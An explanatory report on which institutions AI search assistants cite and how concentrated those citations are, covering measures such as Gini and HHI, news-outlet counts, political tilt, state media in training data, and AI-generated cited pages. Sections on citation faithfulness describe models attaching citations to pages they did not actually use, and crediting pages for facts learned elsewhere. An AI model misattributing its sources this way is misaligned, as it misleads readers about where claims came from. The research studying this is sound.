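# Which institutions AI assistants cite as authorities, and how that concentrates epistemic power

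## How an assistant comes to cite a source, and how concentration is measured

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use a language model to answer questions in prose. Many can also search the web, and one that does so and cites pages in its answer is called an AI search system. The term also covers features of conventional search engines, such as the AI Overviews that Google and Baidu place above their search results. Users of a conventional search engine choose from a page of links. An AI search system does most of the choosing for them by fetching some pages, writing an answer and showing a few citations, which are links or named sources.

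Newspapers, health agencies, universities and government departments all stand to gain from being among the handful of sources an AI assistant cites. Researchers have therefore begun to count which institutions assistants cite, and to ask whether those cited most often gain too much influence over what people believe. That worry rests on two ideas from philosophy, authority and power, which are easy to confuse.

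### Authority and power

In everyday use, an epistemic authority is a person or institution whose word people take as a reason to believe something. Philosophers usually require more. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an institution is an authority for a person in a given domain and at a given time if that person correctly believes that it has superior knowledge in that domain. A quack with devoted patients fails this test because the patients' belief is false. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, whereas expertise requires meeting an absolute standard. A family doctor may be an authority on vaccines for most patients but not for a virologist. Jäger's fullest version adds that the authority must actually help the layperson towards their aims, such as forming true beliefs.

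Epistemic power has no such requirement. It is the ability to shape what other people believe, including by raising or lowering the influence of others, as an editor does when choosing which scientist to quote. Credibility is one source of this power. Attention is another, because people can't accept a claim they have never heard, and a person with a vast audience can spread an idea without seeming especially credible. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) uses the term "institutional advantage" for cases where standing replaces knowledge without anyone noticing. Market position, infrastructure and the right to grant credentials can all have that effect.

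In AI search, the institutions an assistant cites and the company that runs it each hold part of the epistemic power. A cited institution may influence the reader, but the company decides which institutions the reader hears from, and it can change that decision with a new model, search partner or set of instructions. A health agency could appear in every answer about measles this month and in none next month, even if its website stayed the same.

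### From question to citation

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on the surface of certain immune cells.

The system first has to determine whether to search. A request for "the latest" makes a search likely, but systems differ widely in how readily they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They then ran the same 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT conversations through the four companies' models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Part of such differences comes from the instructions that a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the more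 cautious instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts for which it searched fell from 634 to 478. GPT-5.3-chat itself searched for only 140, so most of the gap between the two came from the models rather than the instructions.

If an assistant does not search, it answers from its training data and cannot mention a trial result that a cancer institute published last week. In the donated conversations, travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions did. Google's AI Overviews involve a further decision, because Google shows one only when its systems determine that it adds something to the ordinary results.

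The assistant next rewrites the user's question as search queries. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look through the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is one company's antibody against CCR8, so the search has narrowed from a class of drugs to a single candidate. This benefits the candidate's maker and whoever reports on the conference. If the first results leave out a rival's drug, the assistant may never search for it.

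Google calls this step query fan-out. Its guide for website owners gives the example of a user with a weedy lawn, for whom the system might search at once for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The first query would suit a chemicals firm and the second an organic gardening charity, although the user asked for neither. Amani and colleagues found that the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Later queries were more specific, with exact dates, places and names, some of which came from the earlier results. A source that appears early can therefore benefit again when later queries use its details. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that the engines write new sub-queries each time they answer, and that ChatGPT may also draw on what it has stored about the user. One answer to one person is therefore weak evidence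 of what a system generally cites.

In retrieval, the system fetches documents before the model writes its answer. An institution's pages can be excluded at this step, before anyone compares them with other pages. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a site must allow OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages. Google uses its existing Search index. A site must meet Google's usual technical conditions and be included in generative features through a setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. In workspaces for businesses and universities, OpenAI may also send queries to Microsoft's Bing, so the results may depend on another firm's index.

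Many publishers block AI crawlers themselves. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined robots.txt files, where sites list what crawlers may fetch. Sixty per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler entirely, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The 60% figure overstates the loss at this step, because companies run separate crawlers for training and for search, and a site may block one and admit the other. Still, the gap suggests that reputable sites may lose citations to worse sources because they block crawlers more often.

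The systems also fetch from different parts of the web. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results. If the CCR8 researcher asked two assistants the same question, they could have different sources available to cite before either started writing an answer.

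The system then selects which sources to cite. For each answer that involved a search, ChatGPT received about 28 web addresses and cited four. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that the engines cite mostly from the top of their own rankings, which differ from Google's and Bing's, and that in controlled experiments the order of the sources and the brand names on them changed what a model chose. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages came from domains ranked higher by Tranco than those in the search results as a whole. They describe these domains as more authoritative, but Tranco measures popularity, so the safer reading is that popular sites are more likely to be cited, whether or not they have expertise in a subject such as CCR8.

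### Retrieved, used and shown

The system retrieves some pages, uses some of them to write its answer, and shows some of them to the reader. Most audits cover only the pages shown.

An assistant can use a page without citing it. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had a judge model check each claim against the pages. The citation directly after a claim supported 30 to 46% of claims, and other citations in the same answer supported additional claims. But on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims, depending on the system and setting, were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20% matched no retrieved page. A match does not prove that the system used the page, since the model may have learned the same fact in training, but the institutions behind those uncited pages probably influenced some answers without being credited.

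An earlier audit, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), calls this shortfall the "attribution gap". It covered about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models read a median of ten relevant sites per answer and left a median of five uncredited, while Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's models showed almost no gap, apparently because their logs listed only the pages that the answer cited. These models are long out of date, but outsiders who want to know what a system read still depend on what the company chooses to record.

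The opposite case, a page shown but not used, is harder to detect. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, separate a correct citation, where the page supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the page to produce the claim. For example, a model can recall a drug interaction from training and then attach a page that happens to agree. They ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, twice on each question, once with a document that held the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal signals from one run into the other. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, they could switch the citation on or off by swapping the signal at the name in the question ("Uganda", say, in a question about its capital). That signal seems to mark that the same name occurs in the document. The model's internal state at the answer mattered less than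 they had expected.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the same weakness by altering the passages a model was given. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15% of citations moved to the passage with the planted words, and on a fourth set, drawn from the wider web, 3% did. The test is a little harsh, because the altered passage does contain part of the claim, and the models were small open ones that may cite less accurately than commercial systems. If the large systems do this even some of the time, a page that repeats the right names can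 be cited for a fact that the model got elsewhere.

Some researchers now measure citation and influence separately. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) counts citations and gives each cited page an influence score, which rises if the answer refers to the page early, repeatedly and across several paragraphs, and if its wording is similar to the page's. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) likewise treats exposure, citation and influence on the answer as separate outcomes. Similar wording is only a proxy for influence, but it is a better one than the number of links.

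### Answers without citations

An answer with no links still has sources, because the model learned from text that somebody published. What training stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, is called its parametric knowledge.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one such route. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so in most cases the official label was missing before any model was trained on the text. The team then trained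 a small open model, Llama 2 13B, further on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on a commercial model, so the evidence for those models is indirect. Good Authority, a political science site, reports an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders. The less open a country's media, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with closed media differ from others in many ways. Messing, one of the paper's authors, adds that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media at higher rates than the models in the original study, so the effect does not seem limited to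 older models.

Publishers' decisions about crawling also matter. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state media, defined broadly to include public broadcasters such as the BBC, in the web collections that developers use for training. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share jumped after 2024 mainly because independent outlets opted out of crawling while the controlled ones stayed. (These figures apply 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.) State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers may protect its income but also leave a larger share of the training data to competitors that offer their text for free.

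### Three measures of concentration

Citation counts miss this kind of influence, but they are what outsiders can collect. The usual question is how concentrated the citations are, meaning how large a share goes to a small number of sources. Suppose n outlets receive C citations in total.

The top-k share is the simplest measure:

Top-k share = 100 × (citations to the k most-cited outlets) ÷ C

The share held by the top-ranked domains is easy to understand, but it ignores every domain below the cutoff. It also depends on the questions asked. In the study by Amani and colleagues, the top ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results in the donated conversations and 47.8% in the controlled test.

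The Gini index measures inequality among outlets. Take every pair of outlets once, note the difference between their citation counts, and add up the differences to get D. Then:

Gini = D ÷ (n × C)

The index is 0 when every outlet has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet out of many has nearly all of them. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this index to the domains that AI search systems cite, counting only the sources users can see.

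Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one outlet receives every citation, the HHI is 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same score.

If four outlets receive 7, 5, 4 and 4 citations, 20 in all, the top outlet has 35% of them. The differences between the outlets in each pair are 2, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, so the Gini index is 10 ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.125. The shares are 35, 25, 20 and 20%, so the HHI is 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 400 = 2,650. If the system then also cites six new outlets once each, and the first four keep their citations, there are 26 citations across ten outlets. The differences now add up to 106, so the Gini index rises to 106 ÷ (10 × 26), or about 0.41.

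| Case | Citations | Top-1 share | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four outlets | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 35% | 0.125 | 2,650 |
| Six more outlets, one citation each | 7, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 27% | about 0.41 | about 1,657 |
| First case, with the six counted at zero | 7, 5, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 35% | 0.65 | 2,650 |

Concentration more than tripled on the Gini index but fell by over a third on the HHI, from the equivalent of 3.8 equal outlets to about six. Both figures are correct. The Gini index measures how unequal the outlets on the list are, so adding six newcomers with one citation each raises it. The HHI depends on how much of the total the big outlets hold, which fell. Two studies of the same system can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they use different measures.

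The last row of the table shows how much the Gini index depends on which outlets the analyst counts. If the analyst counts the six outlets from the start, as available but uncited, the index begins at 0.65 and falls to 0.41 when the system cites them. Uncited outlets don't affect the HHI. A system that only ever cites one outlet scores 10,000 on the HHI but 0 on a Gini index of cited outlets, because there is no other outlet to compare it with. For questions about power over belief, the HHI and the top-k share seem more useful, because they track how much of what readers see comes from a few outlets.

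Ownership complicates all three. If one company owns the two outlets with four citations each, it has 40% of the citations in the first case, and the HHI rises from 2,650 to 3,450 even though the assistant cited the same sources.

### Why a count needs a baseline

A 35% share of citations does not by itself show favouritism. If one cancer agency wrote 35 of the 100 good pages on a subject, a system that picked among those pages at random would cite it about 35% of the time. The share has to be compared with a baseline, and each possible baseline has a flaw.

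Zhang and colleagues compare AI assistants with Google and Bing, a natural baseline for testing whether AI has changed anything, but search engines may also favour certain sources. Comparing citations with audience shares shows whether an assistant cites an outlet more than its readership would predict, though a newspaper's readership is a poor guide to who should answer a question on CCR8. Comparing the pages cited with the pages retrieved isolates the selection step but misses any favouritism in what the search engine returned. The supply of good pages is the fairest standard in principle and the hardest to apply, since somebody has to judge which pages are good.

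The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Amani and colleagues compared assistants' citations with the pages the systems retrieved and found that assistants favour popular sites, while Zhang and colleagues compared them with Google and Bing and found that assistants favour less popular ones. Both findings can be right if the systems retrieve pages from less popular sites than a search engine does and then cite the most popular of those sites.

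Even an assistant whose citations match the baseline may leave readers with a narrow choice of sources. Li and colleagues found that state media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large multilingual web collection, and that outlets under government control supply more than half of those. An assistant that gave state media 17.8% of its Uyghur citations would not favour them relative to that collection, but its readers would still get more than a sixth of their sources from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence.

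## News outlets in 366,000 citations from users' own questions

Researchers who audit AI search usually write the questions themselves, so their results depend partly on what they imagine people ask. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, instead used real users' questions from AI Search Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two AI search models and can then pick the one they prefer. From March to May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets.

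People who visit a site for comparing AI models don't represent the general public. The topics Yang found in their questions included AI itself, the stock market, song lyrics and which of two fictional characters would win a fight. Only one of the ten topics, "news updates", was an obvious place for political news. The study is therefore better evidence of which outlets assistants cite in general than of which they cite when asked about an election.

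### How the study sorted the outlets

Yang counted a web domain as a news outlet if it appeared on a list that combined the catalogues of rating firms, such as NewsGuard, with several academic datasets. The list is broad enough to include Healthline, the scientific journal publisher BioMed Central and the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, so the share of citations that went to journalism in the narrow sense was below 9%.

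Yang rated outlets' quality using scores that another team had built from several sets of expert ratings, and called an outlet high-quality if it scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's citations to scored outlets, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. About a fifth of all news citations went to outlets without a score, such as the Chinese portal 163.com.

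The political scores came from a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to American voter records. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats shared its links and +1 if only Republicans did. Yang called outlets below −0.33 left-leaning, those above 0.33 right-leaning and the rest centre. Nobody read the cited articles for slant, so the score reflects only the politics of an outlet's American audience.

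### Concentration at three companies

Reuters accounted for 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and the Associated Press (AP) for 12.2%. Together with the Financial Times, Axios and Time, they made up more than half. Google's most cited news domain was indiatimes.com, home of the Times of India, with only 4.3%, and Perplexity's was the BBC's, with 3.2%.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
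|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| News share of all citations | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Top-20 share of news citations | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The HHI can also be estimated from the shares Yang published for the top 20 outlets. OpenAI's is about 800, equivalent to twelve outlets with equal shares of its news citations. Google's and Perplexity's are both below 130, equivalent to more than 75 equal outlets.

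The last two rows of the table show that Google's citations are more concentrated than Perplexity's by top-20 share but less concentrated by the Gini index. Yang attributes this to Perplexity's long tail of outlets with only one or two citations each, which raises the Gini index as the six newcomers did in the worked example.

Sample size probably matters too. Every outlet on the list has at least one citation, so the Gini index can't reach 1. The index is highest when all outlets but one have a single citation each, and if outlets average m citations, that maximum is roughly 1 − 1/m. Google's models averaged about 6 citations per outlet and Perplexity's about 14, which puts their maximums at 0.84 and 0.93. Google's index was 82% of its maximum and Perplexity's was 83%, so most of the gap between them may be due to Perplexity supplying nearly four times as many news citations. OpenAI is still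 clearly the most concentrated, at 91% of its maximum.

Yang also measured how closely the models agreed, using the cosine similarity between their citation counts for each outlet. The score runs from 0, when two models cite no outlet in common, to 1, when they cite the same outlets in the same proportions. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. Reuters, which was dominant at OpenAI, received 1.5% of Perplexity's news citations and was not in Google's top 20. In early 2025, the assistants' favoured news outlets therefore differed by company, and a user who switched from one OpenAI model to another would have seen much the same outlets.

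That pattern suggests the cause is something a company's models share, such as a search index, a set of instructions or contracts with publishers. Yang could not see inside the systems to find out which. Contracts are plausible. Axios, whose chief executive discussed its paid deal with OpenAI in the Columbia Journalism Review, had 6.7% of OpenAI's news citations and made neither of the other top-20 lists. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one outlet and the AP made all three lists.

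### The claim of a liberal bias

Yang reports a "pronounced liberal bias" at all three companies. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of news citations at OpenAI, 26.3% at Google and 23.6% at Perplexity. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%. The rest, between 73 and 85%, went to the centre. (The paper's text appears to swap the centre shares of Google and Perplexity, since each company's figures add up to 100% only if they change places.)

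Outlets with a mostly Republican audience were clearly rare. It is harder to say whether that amounts to a bias towards the left, partly because of how the outlets are categorised. The study counts the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian as centre, so a reader who thinks of them as liberal will conclude that it understates the tilt. But the left-leaning group includes El País, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina because the Americans who shared them on Twitter were mostly Democrats. That is very little evidence of where they stand in Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese politics. El País, Le Monde and RBC alone account for 3.9 of the left-leaning group's 14.5 percentage points for OpenAI.

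Yang tested whether users' questions caused the tilt with a regression on 9,098 answers to English-language questions. The baseline was 18.5% left-leaning citations and 2.5% right-leaning ones, and the topic of the question made no significant difference to the left-leaning share. Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems. But the problem with foreign outlets appears in this regression too. Answers to users in Mexico and Russia had about ten percentage points more left-leaning citations than answers to users in the United States, even though all the questions were in English.

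The regression also has no variable for supply. If left-leaning outlets published most of the relevant articles, or allowed more crawlers in, a system with no political preference would produce similar figures. Nobody has measured the supply for these questions, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives a rough idea of what the web holds. It classed 94 outlets by the slant of their articles, 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, and looked for them in three open training datasets. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 80 to 86% of the documents from these outlets. The corresponding share of citations in Yang's data is 95 to 98%. The two studies label outlets differently, and a training dataset is not a search index, but these numbers suggest that supply could explain much of the tilt, though not all of it.

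Giving every model the same list of outlets partly controls for supply. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a test in which models had ten outlets to cite from. ChatGPT and Claude mostly chose the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. This pattern looks more like a preference than an effect of supply. But the models often cited sources outside the list (62.5% of Claude's citations and 99.4% of Gemini's), and the listed outlets may not have covered the claims equally well. Experiments that change only the outlet's name on an identical story rule out differences in coverage.

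Ordinary Google and Bing results also leaned left on average when Zhang and colleagues scored domains with Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets on their content instead of their audience. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used the same ratings to compare Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results for the same searches. The AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and significantly more centrist and right-leaning ones, a slight shift to the right relative to ordinary Google. Only about a fifth of the domains had a rating, and most of the searches were not about politics.

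The direction can also differ from country to country. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a system that answered questions in Iceland. Of 153 references to outlets covered by a national media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The sample is small and includes only nine outlets, so the paper presents the result as exploratory. Still, it shows that an assistant can leave out a country's most widely used news source, which a left-right score alone would not reveal.

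A stronger test would compare citations with several outside standards, as *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) does for the visibility of political parties. It compares the output of Google and ChatGPT with election results, opinion polls and the share of news stories that mention each party. None of these is neutral either, since a party can receive heavy coverage because of a scandal. But a tilt relative to all three would be much harder to dismiss than a tilt relative to an assumed even split. For now, the data in Yang's paper support a narrower claim than the paper makes: the assistants seldom cited outlets that Republicans share, and mostly cited outlets with a mixed American audience.

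### What users preferred

Because visitors to the Arena chose between answers, Yang could also test whether they cared which outlets an answer cited. The test used 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. It relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning head-to-head results into scores:

Probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

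Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights fitted to the users' choices. Yang included the answer's length, the number of citations, the share that went to news, and the political leaning and quality of the outlets. Users chose longer answers more often, but none of the other features had a statistically significant effect.

This doesn't prove that users are indifferent. Right-leaning outlets received about 1% of the citations, so very few comparisons could have shown whether users liked or disliked them. Low-quality outlets were more common, but they still received only 4 to 10% of the citations to outlets with a quality score. The data also don't record users' politics, so opposite preferences among Democrats and Republicans could have cancelled out. The result does suggest that companies face little pressure from users over which news sources they cite. If OpenAI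 had replaced Reuters with another agency of similar quality, its answers would probably have won about as often, and Reuters would have lost more than a fifth of OpenAI's news citations.

### Later counts of news outlets

OpenAI's list seems to have changed since then. The evidence comes from Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams and so has a commercial interest in finding that press coverage gets a company into AI answers. Its *Generative Pulse* (2026) covers more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reports that "earned media", coverage that a company has not paid for, makes up 84% of citations. That category also includes government pages, academic research and encyclopedias, which few press officers help produce. Journalism alone makes up 27%.

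Even 27% is three times Yang's figure, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Muck Rack writes its own prompts about 17 industries, and some of the prompts name particular companies. Prompts about industry trends led to journalism citations at more than twice the rate of how-to questions. A count based on such prompts is closer to what a marketing department would see than to what the public sees.

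Muck Rack's rankings are more useful because the company has repeated them. In July 2025, according to MediaPost, its top outlets for ChatGPT were Reuters, Axios, AP, Time, Financial Times and Forbes. The first five are also Yang's top five for OpenAI, in a different order. Both counts used versions of GPT-4o (for Muck Rack's, see Axios 2025) but entirely different questions, so their agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's models did favor these outlets at that time.

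By May 2026 Reuters was not among ChatGPT's three most cited domains in any of the 17 industries, while Axios was among them in 13. Yet Reuters came first in the ranking of publications in *Which journalists and news outlets are most cited by AI answer engines?* (Ponsford, 2026), which was based on 15 million Muck Rack citations across four assistants. A general news agency can lead overall by picking up citations in every industry without leading in any. Only four general news outlets made that ranking, and most of the rest were trade and specialist titles. For a question about coffee, an assistant may well cite a coffee trade magazine.

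Muck Rack's article on these counts, *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* (2026), appeared under the company's byline on the website of KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, in August 2026. An assistant that cited the page would appear to be citing a local newsroom.

### The 2026 audit and AI-generated sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took 432 questions on politics and health from the same Arena collection that Yang used, and 280 on the environment from users of a climate chatbot. All the questions were in English and relevant to the United States. The Gini index for the four systems combined was 0.68.

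That does not show a fall from the 0.83 that Yang found at OpenAI, because Yang's index covers only news outlets, while this one covers every domain, including Wikipedia, Reddit and government sites. The questions also differ, and so does the way they were asked, because Allaham and Diakopoulos used the assistants' public websites. They counted 14.7 sources per ChatGPT answer, against 1.8 for OpenAI's models in Yang's data. Some of that rise may be real, but Muck Rack's report from the same month gives an average of five for ChatGPT, so the counting method evidently matters a great deal.

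News outlets were much less prominent in this audit. Only two, the Guardian and the American public broadcaster PBS, were among the 25 most cited domains, and together they received 1.1% of all citations. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, but nearly half of those government citations went to PubMed and PubMed Central, two US government databases that host or index other people's research. It is hardly surprising or worrying that a system cites scientific papers more than newspapers on questions about health and climate.

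The audit's main purpose was to find out how many of the cited pages were AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted the text of 19,154 pages, 73% of the total, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of these pages. The rate was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

The true figure could be higher. In a preliminary test, Pangram correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The 31% is accurate only if AI produced all 105 articles, which could not be confirmed. A flagged page is also not necessarily wrong. Pangram flagged 44 pages on PubMed Central, where a researcher may have used AI to polish the English of a sound paper.

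Of the flagged pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most cited domains. Many were on obscure sites with authoritative names, such as iere.org and biologyinsights.com, where Pangram flagged every cited page. This complicates the case against concentration, because a system that cites more widely has more unknown sites to vet. Copilot, which spread its citations most widely (a Gini index of 0.49, with only 15.6% of citations going to its top 25 domains), also cited the most AI-generated pages, though four systems are too few to establish a rule.

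Pangram also flagged pages from established outlets, including 35 of the 78 cited pages from the Times of India. In Gemini's answers on politics, the newspaper's domain supplied more flagged pages than any other. A year earlier, Google's models had cited that domain more than any other news source.

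## British news questions, national and local

Most of the questions behind those counts were not about news, and they came from people in many countries. Questions about one country's news allow a closer comparison, because researchers already know which outlets its public uses. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which the BBC still dominated even though a fifth of the population now gets news from AI. Yet in late 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini each answered a hundred British news questions without citing the BBC.

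### One hundred questions to four systems

That result comes from *AI's got news for you* (2026), by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank. In October and November 2025, they put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Another assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*). Powell and Jung counted only the links in the text of an answer, because a list at the bottom may include pages that the assistant didn't use.

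| System | Most-cited news brand | Answers citing that brand | Brand's share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |

IPPR's main measure of concentration is the leading brand's share of news links, which averages 34% across four AI systems. The Guardian led on two systems and the BBC on the other two, so no outlet had 34% of the links across all four. On average, the leading brand had four times as many links as the runner-up. News outlets supplied 40% of all links and government websites 23%.

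After the Guardian, ChatGPT cited Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times most often. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the press release for the study, puts the Telegraph at 4% of ChatGPT's answers, the television channel GB News at 3%, the Sun at 1% and the Daily Mail at 0%. Its headline is that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. That is accurate but less telling than it sounds, because ChatGPT never cited the BBC in the study, so any outlet cited even once would rank above it.

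A hundred questions are enough to establish the big differences but not the small ones. The Guardian appeared in 58 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 67%. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini may be chance, and so may the order of the Telegraph and GB News. The BBC's zero on ChatGPT doesn't prove that ChatGPT never cites it, since an outlet cited in 3% of answers would be absent from about one such test in twenty. The figure for AI Overviews is based on only 61 answers, because Google didn't produce an overview for the other questions. The BBC appeared in 32 of the 61, so someone who typed all 100 questions into Google would have seen it in an overview slightly less often than in Perplexity's answers.

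Powell and Jung also warn that the systems' choice of sources can change overnight, and the companies have since replaced their models, so the results are best read as a record of autumn 2025.

### Comparison with older routes to the news

British news was concentrated long before AI, so a 34% share doesn't by itself show that concentration has increased. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (2026), the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen took the shares that Powell and Jung published for each system's top ten news brands and calculated the HHI, the sum of the squared shares. Nielsen compared the results with figures from earlier work with Richard Fletcher on how people in Britain reached online news in 2017, whether by going directly to a news site or through search engines, news aggregators or social media. All four AI systems were far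 more concentrated than any of these routes, including direct access, the most concentrated in 2017.

The published link shares allow a rough check, because an HHI can't be lower than the square of the largest share. The largest outlet's share alone puts the HHI at at least 729 for ChatGPT, 961 for Perplexity, 1,369 for Gemini and 1,681 for AI Overviews. Nielsen treats 2,000 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

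These minimums are also much higher than the HHIs of under 130 for Google and Perplexity in Yang's data from a few months earlier. The systems probably didn't change that much in half a year. Yang's wider mix of questions spread the citations over Indian, Russian and American outlets, whereas every system cites the same few newsrooms when asked about British politics. A count that pools countries can hide high concentration within each of them.

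Nielsen acknowledges the comparison's main weakness, which is that most of the 2017 data came from passively tracking what people did online, while the AI data came from prompts. Tracking gives the most weight to whatever people read most. If a million people follow a football transfer and a thousand follow a planning bill, the tracked data reflect that ratio, while a test with one question on each treats them as equal. Tracking also records only what users opened. A search page in 2017 might have listed ten newspapers, but the data would include only the one the user clicked. The AI test records the sources the system offered, even if the user opened none of them. The two datasets are also eight years apart, and people's news habits have changed in that time for reasons unrelated to AI.

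Sample size matters less. Small samples raise an HHI by an average of (10,000 − HHI) ÷ n for n independent citations. If 40% of about 2,500 links went to news outlets, each system had about 250 news links, which would add fewer than 40 points. The true excess is probably somewhat larger because links in the same answer are not independent, but it couldn't produce a gap as large as the one Nielsen describes.

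*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) makes a closer comparison because it measures citations and web traffic for the same outlets, country by country. The citation counts cover ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, AI Overviews and Grok and come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software. On all five systems, citations were more concentrated than traffic, and the difference was too consistent across countries to be chance (p < 0.000001). The study still compares answers to a company's prompts with visits by real people, but it removes the gap in time and the mismatch in outlets, and its result is in the same direction as Nielsen's.

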